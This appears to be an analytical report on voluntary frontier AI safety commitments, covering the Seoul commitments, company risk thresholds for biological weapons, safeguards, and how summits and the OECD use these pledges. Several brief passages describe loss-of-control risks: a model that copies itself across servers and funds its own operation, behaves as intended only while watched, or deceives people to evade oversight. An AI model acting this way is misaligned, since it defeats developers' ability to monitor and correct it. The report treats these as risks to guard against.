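# Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments as tools of international coordination

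## Background: company safety promises and why governments collect them

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models. A company states which severe dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these promises in 2023, and governments began collecting them almost at once, first in Washington and then at a series of international summits. Governments did so because they had few other ways to influence a technology that a small number of firms were developing quickly and largely without laws written for it. The promises are voluntary, so a company may decline to make them, and breaking one carries no legal penalty in itself. A few legislatures have since made parts of them compulsory.

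### Frontier models and the risks at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, while a narrow system does a single job, such as recognising faces. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by the states at the first summit and published by the UK government, uses almost the same definition. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as narrow systems capable of causing harm at that level.

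Under a definition of this kind, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is, even though its capabilities haven't changed. The model used for comparison also determines which companies have obligations under a pledge, as the first White House pledge of 2023 shows. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces a change in that pledge's scope. In July it covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. In September, when more companies signed, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company that trailed the leaders could have kept releasing new models without the pledge ever applying to them.

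Most of the promises concern three dangers. The first is that a model could give someone the expertise they lack to make biological or chemical weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes OpenAI's threshold for this danger. A model meets it if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help to a "novice" with basic relevant training in creating a known biological or chemical threat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out help of this kind. Those results are weaker evidence of danger than a test showing that a model can provide the help.

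Cyberattack is the least speculative of the dangers. Models could automate or improve attacks, for instance on power or water systems, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations. Loss of human control is the most contested danger and the hardest to test for. It covers models that act against their developers' intentions in ways the developers cannot detect or stop. METR's examples are a model that copies itself across servers and earns money to keep itself running, and one that behaves as intended only while its developers are watching.

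Companies do not give these dangers equal attention. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, all but Cohere's cover biological or chemical weapons. Fewer cover loss of control: xAI and Naver name it explicitly and Google DeepMind lists "misalignment", while Meta and G42 cover only weapons and cyberattack. Several companies also track a related ability, automating AI research, because a model that speeds up the development of its successors leaves less time to notice any of the other problems.

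### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a company's published document on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its frontier models. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists "Frontier AI Frameworks" and "Safety and Security Frameworks" as other general terms for these documents.

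Most of these promises are built around the if-then commitment, a promise to take a given measure if a model proves to have a given capability. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a company finds that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, then it will tighten its security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use in real time.

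To put such a promise into practice, the company first works out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe. It then identifies the dangerous ability that would make the difference and sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which it has promised to add safeguards or stop. During development and before release, its staff or outside specialists test the model for that ability. They try to draw out the model's best performance, because a weak test would make a dangerous model look safe. If the model reaches the threshold, or comes too close to rule that out, the company must add the safeguards. Some protect the public from misuse of the released model, while others protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run without restrictions. If the safeguards are inadequate, most frameworks call for withholding the model or stopping work on it.

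Conditional commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on what should happen if they do. A company that expects no such ability for ten years gives up little by promising to act if one appears. The weakness of these commitments is that they depend on where the company sets the threshold and who reads the test results.

METR introduced the idea of company frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. METR first compared these policies in August 2024, when it had three. At the end of 2025 it had twelve, from companies in the United States, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and from the partly British Google DeepMind.

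### The coordination problem

The companies able to build frontier models are based in a handful of countries, with the United States and China well ahead, but their users are spread much more widely. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, although adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A pathogen or malicious software made with a model's help may do damage in a country whose government had no say in how the developer tested the model. The states at Bletchley, including China and the United States, acknowledged that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".

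Caution can put a developer at a commercial disadvantage. Suppose two companies are each about to finish a comparable model. One cannot rule out that its model would help a novice build a weapon, so it spends two months on filters and security before release. The other skips testing and starts selling immediately. The careful company loses two months of revenue and perhaps some customers permanently, while the public is hardly safer, because anyone who wants the dangerous help can get it from the competitor. Both companies might prefer that both had waited, but neither can bring that about alone. The problem is small for a filter that rarely affects legitimate users, but larger for a halt in training, which could make a company lose its place in the market. Governments face a similar problem, since one that slows its own companies may let foreign ones take the lead.

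States have sometimes used treaties to deal with similar problems, but no treaty governs the development of frontier models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that he wanted one worldwide agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Even if he succeeds, the agreement is a year away, and as of 2026 developers can produce several generations of models in a year.

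### Why governments ask for promises

A government can ask for a promise even from a firm over which it has little authority. Britain is the clearest case. It convened the first summit without regulating frontier development at home, and an invitation to a summit was one of its stronger tools. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) judge that Britain has limited leverage because it lacks the United States' direct influence over the industry, the European Union's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight.

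Governments can also obtain pledges faster than they can pass laws. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House presented its company pledges as a bridge to government action, and the signatories agreed to keep to them until regulation on the same issues came into force. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that legislates early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence, so a pledge to publish is partly a way for governments to find out what a sensible law would contain. Companies in different legal systems can also follow one text, because no legislature has to pass it.

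Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary commitments are flexible but identify several drawbacks. Without penalties or monitoring, a company may sign and then do nothing, or do part of what it promised in a way that no outsider can check, and still appear responsible. They also argue that measures needing coordinated action are less likely to succeed when they are voluntary. They base this argument on how markets behave, not on anything their study measured, but it matters because coordinated action is what diplomats hope to get from these promises.

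### Four kinds of instrument

News reports use "commitment", "accord", "declaration" and "principles" loosely. It is more useful to ask who promises what to whom.

A company's own policy is one firm's promise to the public, and the firm can rewrite it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

In a joint pledge, several companies make the same written promises to a government. Seven American firms did so at the White House in July 2023, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023). Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are another joint pledge. The British and South Korean governments announced them in May 2024 with 16 signatories,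 and 20 organisations have now agreed to them. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to publishing its own safety framework. The number of frameworks more than doubled in 2025, the year of the deadline for publishing them, but binding European rules were approaching at the same time, so the increase cannot be attributed to the pledge alone.

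The latest joint pledge to the US government is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police.

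In a declaration between states, such as the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul Declaration, governments make promises to one another and companies promise nothing. The Seoul Declaration is separate from the Seoul commitments, although they share a name and date. Ten countries and the European Union signed the declaration, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a further statement the next day.

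Under binding law, by contrast, the state imposes duties on a company whether or not the company agrees. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Companies may choose whether to sign the accompanying code of practice, but the code is a way to comply with a law they cannot opt out of.

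Company policies, joint pledges and declarations between states are all soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct but are not legally binding. A company that breaks a soft-law promise may still lose customers, staff or a regulator's goodwill, and a legislature may later copy the promise into a statute.

Some texts fit the scheme badly. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are ten values for AI that came out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III. Constantin (2026) reported in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and others helped to draw them up. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published them. They are soft law in a broad sense, but are neither a pledge to a government nor an agreement between states.

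### Main pledges and meetings

The table lists the main events in order. The New Delhi summit dates come from BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications* (2026), a briefing on the scientific assessment.

| Date | Pledge or meeting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House: seven US companies make voluntary commitments | Fortune |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park: first AI Safety Summit and Bletchley Declaration | UK government |
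| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul: AI Seoul Summit, Seoul commitments and Seoul Declaration | Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources; AGORA |
| February 2025 | Paris: AI Action Summit | Bengio and colleagues |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi: India AI Impact Summit | BISI |
| 29 September 2026 | White House: six US companies sign the White House accord | Basu; Duball |
| 4 December 2026 | Britain: publication of the Dumfries House Principles | ABC News |

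## What the Seoul commitments ask and how company frameworks answer

Sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government added more organisations to the list in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit.

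The text of the commitments, which AGORA reproduces in full, is about a thousand words long. The only deadline is in the opening paragraphs, which made the companies' safety frameworks, "focused on severe risks", due by the next summit, in France. A company may change its approach if it explains publicly what it changed and why. The opening also lists existing good practices, many of which appear in the White House pledges of 2023, such as hiring people to attack a model to find faults, protecting unreleased weights from thieves and insiders, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and audio. Eight numbered commitments follow, grouped under three outcomes.

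### Outcome 1: managing the risk

Under commitment I, a company must assess a model's risks across its life cycle, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should cover the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider test results, including those from third-party evaluators and home governments, but again only "as appropriate", so a company that never let an outsider test its models could argue that it had complied.

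The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight commitments, each time qualifying a duty that would make the company act earlier or involve others.

Under Commitment II, the most important of the commitments, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The commitment does not specify who judges a risk intolerable, but in practice the company does, because it sets the thresholds. Its home government and other "trusted actors" should contribute where appropriate, and the thresholds should be consistent with any relevant international agreements its home government has joined. The company should also explain how it arrived at each threshold, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models come to the thresholds.

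A note at the end of the text lets companies define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. This gives them a wide choice, because risk and capability are different quantities. A risk threshold might be a one in a thousand chance per year of an attack that kills ten thousand people. To apply it, a company would have to estimate how many people want to carry out such an attack, how often they would fail without the model, and how often its safeguards would stop them. A capability threshold avoids most of that estimation because it depends only on what the model can do, which a company can test, but it leaves open how much danger follows. The same note comes closest to requiring that thresholds be measurable: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." It does not specify whether outsiders should be able to make that assessment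 or only the company's own staff.

Under Commitments III and IV, a company describes how it will choose and apply safeguards, and it continues developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, stays below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

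That last promise is the strongest in the document, and the UK government put it near the top of its press release, which described companies as committed to stopping "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". The summary is fair but omits how much the company controls. The same firm sets the risk threshold, measures the model against it and decides whether the safeguards suffice, so even a company acting in good faith might never have to stop.

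Commitment V is looser, and it would be hard to show that a company had broken it. Companies will "continually invest" in their ability to carry out commitments I–IV and will take account of emerging standards and best practice.

### Outcomes 2 and 3: accountability and transparency

Commitment VI is the only one under the second outcome. Companies agree to follow the first five commitments, keep their internal governance under review, and assign roles and "sufficient resources" to the work.

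Commitment VII requires companies to report publicly on how they are carrying out the other commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit" of publishing it, and they make that judgment themselves. They should still share confidential details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. Commitment VIII requires them to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. A company could therefore keep this commitment by stating that none of these groups take part.

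The commitments define "home government" as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. This is a narrow choice for an instrument announced at an international summit. States whose citizens use a model, or might die from its misuse, have no role of their own in the text unless the developer's home government brings them in, though they can read what the company publishes.

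The commitments do not define several of their most important terms, including "severe", "adequately" and "trusted actors". They name no particular danger, such as biological weapons or loss of control. They also create no body to receive the frameworks and no procedure for complaints. Some of this vagueness was probably necessary to get Zhipu.ai, Meta and Samsung to agree to the same text.

### The structure that frameworks share

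Companies have filled the gaps in broadly similar ways. In August 2024, METR described the features shared by the first three policies as expanding on the high-level aims agreed at Seoul. Its December 2025 comparison of twelve policies lists nine shared elements. These include the thresholds, safeguards and stopping conditions that make up an if-then commitment, as well as when to test, who oversees the work, and how the company will revise the policy. The March 2025 edition already listed nine elements, so the form settled early.

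METR proposed this kind of policy, so it is not a detached observer, and it was looking for what the policies share. Its comparison is good evidence that the documents have the same parts, but weaker evidence that those parts serve the same function. METR cautions that some policies differ substantially. Nvidia and Cohere, for example, emphasise risks specific to particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophic risks.

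Legislators have also adopted this kind of framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compared company policies with the European Union's code of practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and found the three governments converging on a published framework built around dangerous capabilities. It recommends that China, where a Shanghai laboratory has drafted a model framework, require one too. The European code goes a little further than the Seoul commitments. Companies still write their own risk tiers, but they must define them by measurable capabilities and include at least one tier that no current model has reached.

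The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share a common form but vary widely within it, for example on accountability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then share the decision with the board. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for a Risk Report every three to six months, with a public notice of each redaction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives oversight to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, who recommend safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which its AI laboratory Google DeepMind maintains, assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and describes the company's governance in one paragraph. A commentary on that document, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the governance section thin and finds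 that the company still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability. Google "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

These documents also change often. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company's website still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's version 3.1 dates from 17 April 2026. OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate document showing how its practices fit Californian and European law, while keeping the framework as the foundation. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework because a model called Astra had come close to the top threshold for cyberattack.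 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company was still using the framework to classify Astra on 1 September.

### One danger in detail: help with biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best case for comparing the frameworks, since almost all of them cover this risk and companies have tested for it for years. If the frameworks shared a standard for any risk, they should share one here.

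Anthropic has two thresholds, both of which also cover chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence now holds such projects back. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. The company revised this threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely.

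OpenAI's "High" threshold, quoted earlier, concerns meaningful help to a novice. Google defines its critical level by actors' resources instead of their education. A model reaches it if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower, "tracked" level for help that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm.

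| Company and version | Threshold | How the company decides | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026), non-novel weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon and using it | Case-by-case analysis with no test fixed in advance | "ASL-3" protections, including filters, access controls and security for weights |
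| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026), novel weapons | Model replaces scarce specialists for a well-funded team | As above | Protections at least as strong across more uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, against a 2021 baseline | Company evaluations and threat models; Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
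| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026), critical level | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale, against a baseline without generative AI | Early warning evaluations and expert analysis | Security Level 2+ recommended for weights; safety case and internal review before external release |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026), tracked level | Help to the same actors that creates a material risk of significant harm | As above | Safeguards and internal review before external release |

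None of these thresholds includes a test score that decides whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic used to specify its evaluations in advance. It stopped in October 2024 because, it said, a predefined test could miss a new risk or trigger a warning too early, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It now builds an argument from whatever evidence it has. The reasons are sound, since a model can score full marks on a written virology exam without being much help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying, and a test that was hard in 2024 may no longer separate one frontier model from another. But dropping fixed tests, even poor ones, took away something outsiders could check.

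Google's procedure has more visible steps. Before a new frontier model's first external release, staff run "early warning evaluations", giving the model tools and extra computing time so that they don't underestimate what a determined user could get from it. They compare the results with an alert threshold. Google sets this threshold below the critical level so that a model should reach it before becoming dangerous. An alert prompts further analysis, with outside experts "as needed", and a response plan. If the analysts conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

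In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI announced that it expected coming models to reach its High capability threshold and set out its safeguards ahead of time. This is the cautious way to handle an uncertain threshold, but readers therefore cannot infer test results from a public declaration of "High".

METR says that a fourth signatory, xAI, and another developer, Magic, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the companies in its sample. A benchmark score is the same number for everyone, but it is hard to know what that number means for a person working in a laboratory. No published method converts a benchmark score into OpenAI's "meaningful" help or Google's "severe scale".

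### What the safeguards consist of

The companies are more alike in the safeguards they apply. Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections are the most fully described. Anthropic's 2024 plan gave them four layers. Access controls decide who may use a less restricted version of the model. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read each request and each answer as the model writes it, and can cut the answer off. Slower, more thorough monitoring looks for misuse that the classifiers missed, and a rapid response team patches new ways of getting past the protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, counts these protections among the measures Anthropic promises to take whatever its competitors do. Google lists similar tools, including monitoring, user verification and rewards for people who report weaknesses, but leaves the choice among them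 to the team responsible for each release.

Neither Google nor Anthropic promises to protect model weights from theft by the most capable governments. Google's Security Level 2+ starts from the second level of a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google reasons that the people whom a model would help most with a biological weapon are unlikely to be good at stealing the model. Since a revision in May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has not covered sophisticated insiders. Two models that cross nominally the same biological risk threshold may therefore have different protection against a disloyal engineer.

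The frameworks differ most on when to stop developing or deploying a model, the subject of commitment IV. OpenAI will not deploy a "High" model until its safeguards are good enough. It also requires safeguards for a model that reaches the next level, "Critical", during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Google requires safeguards against biological misuse only for external release. It may keep developing the model, or use it internally, as long as it considers the security of the weights adequate. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It now commits to delay only in certain competitive situations, while reserving the right to pause in others. All three frameworks set out a process for when risk exceeds the threshold, as the Seoul commitments require, but a promise not to develop a model at all is much harder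 to find in them.

### Would a model over one line be over the others?

A model that crosses one company's threshold would often cross the others' too. For example, a model that could guide a chemistry graduate through making and releasing a pathogen capable of killing a million people would cross the thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The frameworks differ on models closer to the thresholds, which are the ones companies have to decide about.

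A model might be excellent at helping a novice produce a known pathogen but no help in spreading it. OpenAI's threshold covers this model because it concerns creating the threat. Anthropic's does not clearly cover it, because the model must help people both to make or obtain the weapon and to use it. A second model might help with every step, but only for an agent that might kill dozens. On a literal reading, this model is High at OpenAI, whose threshold sets no minimum number of victims, though the framework as a whole is about severe harm. At Anthropic it would probably fall short of "catastrophic damages", and at Google it might reach the tracked level but not the critical one. A third model might be useless to beginners but very useful to a trained virologist with a small budget. Google's threshold could cover that virologist, whereas OpenAI's refers to a novice and Anthropic's lower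 threshold refers to an undergraduate.

How much help a model must give to reach the High threshold is just as uncertain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, points out that the threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a threat or one that enables all of them. If a million people with the relevant background tried, a hundred would succeed under the first reading and all of them under the second.

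Google's use of expected harm is more precise in principle:

additional expected harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, using invented figures, that a thousand people make an attempt, the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a success kills 10,000 people. The additional expected harm is 900 deaths. If only five hundred people try, the same model adds 450. So a model could cross Google's line because the world had become more dangerous, while its status under OpenAI's wording would stay the same. Google ties its estimate to reference scenarios, which narrows the problem, but the result then depends on the scenarios its staff choose.

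The frameworks also use different baselines to measure how much help a model provides. OpenAI compares it with what was available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons with the best models of 2023. Help that a 2023 model could already provide therefore counts under OpenAI's and Google's baselines but not towards Anthropic's threshold.

To turn these into one standard, the companies would have to agree on who counts as a novice, which weapons and stages of an attack are in scope, what the comparison group may use, how to score the results, and how large a difference crosses the line. Such agreement is possible, and drug regulators settle comparable questions for clinical trials. The frameworks answer some of these questions, but not the same ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that when safety rests on arguments instead of set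 tests, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It suggests that third parties should eventually judge all of them.

For now, a government can use the Seoul commitments to check that a company has a threshold, a process and a named safeguard. But if one company reports that its new model is below its threshold for biological weapons, and a rival reports that its model is above its own threshold, the government cannot tell from those two statements which model is more dangerous.

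## How summits and international bodies use company commitments

Governments use company promises in ways that don't depend on comparing firms' thresholds. Summit hosts have collected companies' signatures, and ministers have tried to base international standards on what the companies signed. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has sent companies a questionnaire, and scientists have given governments surveys of the companies' frameworks. In September 2026 the heads of two frontier companies described their promises to the UN Security Council and asked states for something stronger.

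### Gathering signatures

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit and used the event itself as their main tool for coordinating company commitments. They got sixteen companies, headquartered in six countries, to agree to a single text, announced the names on the first day and published the list.

The list helped the ministers who met the next day. In a press release of 22 May 2024, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government called company signatures from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe "a world first". Zhipu.ai's pledge gave the list a signatory from China, whose government took part in the ministers' talks in person but did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The 27 countries that signed alongside the European Union included the home governments of all the other companies.

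Companies seldom explain fully why they sign, so outsiders have to infer their reasons from what signing required of them. It required very little of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because each had already published a framework. The others took on substantial work, but they had about nine months to do it and wide freedom over the content. Signing also put smaller developers such as Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute on the same list as OpenAI, which helps a firm sell to ministries or recruit researchers. Staying away had a disadvantage too, since anyone could see from the published list who was missing. Firms that expected regulation also had reason to help define responsible conduct while the definition was still loose. All of this is compatible with sincere concern about the risks, and outsiders cannot tell from a signature which motive was stronger.

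The hosts obtained a list of companies and a deadline for each to produce a document. They had no say over the agenda of the French summit where the documents were due.

### A starting point for shared thresholds

At Seoul, ministers divided the work of defining risk thresholds between companies and governments, and took the harder part themselves. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on "thresholds where risks become severe".

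The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. One was a model that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups to develop, produce, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The "or" means that help with any one stage would count, so this description is wider than Anthropic's lower threshold. The other was a model able to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself and adapting. But the ministers did not settle how much help is "meaningful", and without that nobody can test a model against their description. They aimed to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society for discussion before the Paris summit of February 2025.

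If the arrangement had worked, governments would have compared the frameworks, adopted whatever common ground they found, and agreed on international thresholds. Under the Seoul commitments, companies would then have been expected to keep their own thresholds consistent with that agreement.

The companies' frameworks and the governments' proposals were due at the same summit, so officials had to draft common thresholds before most companies had written their own.

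Politics was a bigger obstacle. By the time of the Paris summit, Britain and the United States both had new governments, and France had planned a programme about investment, public-interest AI and AI's environmental impact. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About sixty countries signed a closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments but included no thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. The British government, which had promised at Seoul to keep "the leading role" in these discussions, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

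Capability thresholds returned to diplomacy in 2026, after AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into real computer systems. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked companies for safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would then lead governments to meet, as well as oblige the company to add safeguards. The leaders did not say whose threshold would count or who would announce that a model had crossed it.

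Seven weeks later, on 9 November, heads of government and company chiefs met in Paris and signed a single text, whereas at Seoul the companies and ministers had signed separate ones. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Britain, Japan, Canada and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. Five of the companies, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, were original Seoul signatories. The list does not include Google, Meta, Amazon or xAI, nor the United States or China.

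The signatories named the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork and promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, covering loss of control and misuse, including cyberattack and biological weapons. Developers also committed to "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. That is more specific than anything in the Seoul text, under which companies describe their safeguards but don't have to adopt any particular one. Other clauses are as loose as those in the Seoul text. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives outsiders little access today could call that an existing arrangement.

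The text was still changing when governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated the day of the meeting, names only six states, along with the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society signatories, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. This version calls for "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The version the Dutch government published the next day adds verification to that list.

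The word "threshold" does not appear in the Dutch text, and the signatories set no date for the common framework. Starting with shared tests is still a sensible change from 2024, when ministers tried to agree on thresholds without a common way to measure models against them. If two companies run the same evaluation under the same conditions, a government can see which model did better at the dangerous task, even if the companies disagree about where to set the threshold.

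### A common form for reporting

The Seoul commitments commit companies to reporting publicly on what they have done, but each company chooses the form of its report. The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, tried to provide a common form. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, its leaders agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They developed the code through the Hiroshima Process, named after the city where Japan had hosted the G7 summit that May.

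The code lists eleven actions and is broader than the Seoul commitments. Under the code, developers should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, watch for misuse after release, publish what their models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect their systems from intruders. They should also label AI-generated content, support technical standards, protect personal data and do some work on problems such as climate change and health. The actions do not include setting a threshold or saying when a company would stop.

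For more than a year after the G7 published its Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, companies had no standard way to show that they were following it. At the G7's request, the OECD designed a questionnaire, tested it with companies in 2024 and opened it in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Its seven parts cover how a company identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what research it funds, and how its work serves wider human interests. Companies answer largely in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

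Twenty organisations took part in the first cycle in 2025. Before the questionnaire opened, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had pledged to report, as had many Japanese firms, including Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. In an analysis that September, the OECD found that the larger technology companies had more advanced practices, especially for judging risks to society as a whole. Few other organisations had working tools for marking AI-generated content.

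When every company answers the same questions, their answers are easier to compare than twenty policies with different headings. An official can see whether a company wrote four pages on incident handling or four lines. Smaller firms can borrow methods from larger ones. When a company reports again in a later cycle, readers can compare its new answers with its earlier ones.

But the OECD does not audit the answers, and most of them describe procedures. Suppose two companies both report that outside experts attacked their models before release, but one hired forty biologists for a month and the other gave three people access for an afternoon. Their answers will look alike unless the companies volunteer those details. A government that reads only a description of the procedure also won't learn what the experts found.

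The Paris declaration of November 2026 would go further on this point. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format to ensure comparability", and to create a shared public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. If they carry this out, outsiders will be able to compare results as well as procedures. The value of that comparison will depend largely on what counts as "non-sensitive", because companies have the best reasons to withhold the findings that matter most for biological weapons or cyberattack.

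### Surveying the frameworks for governments

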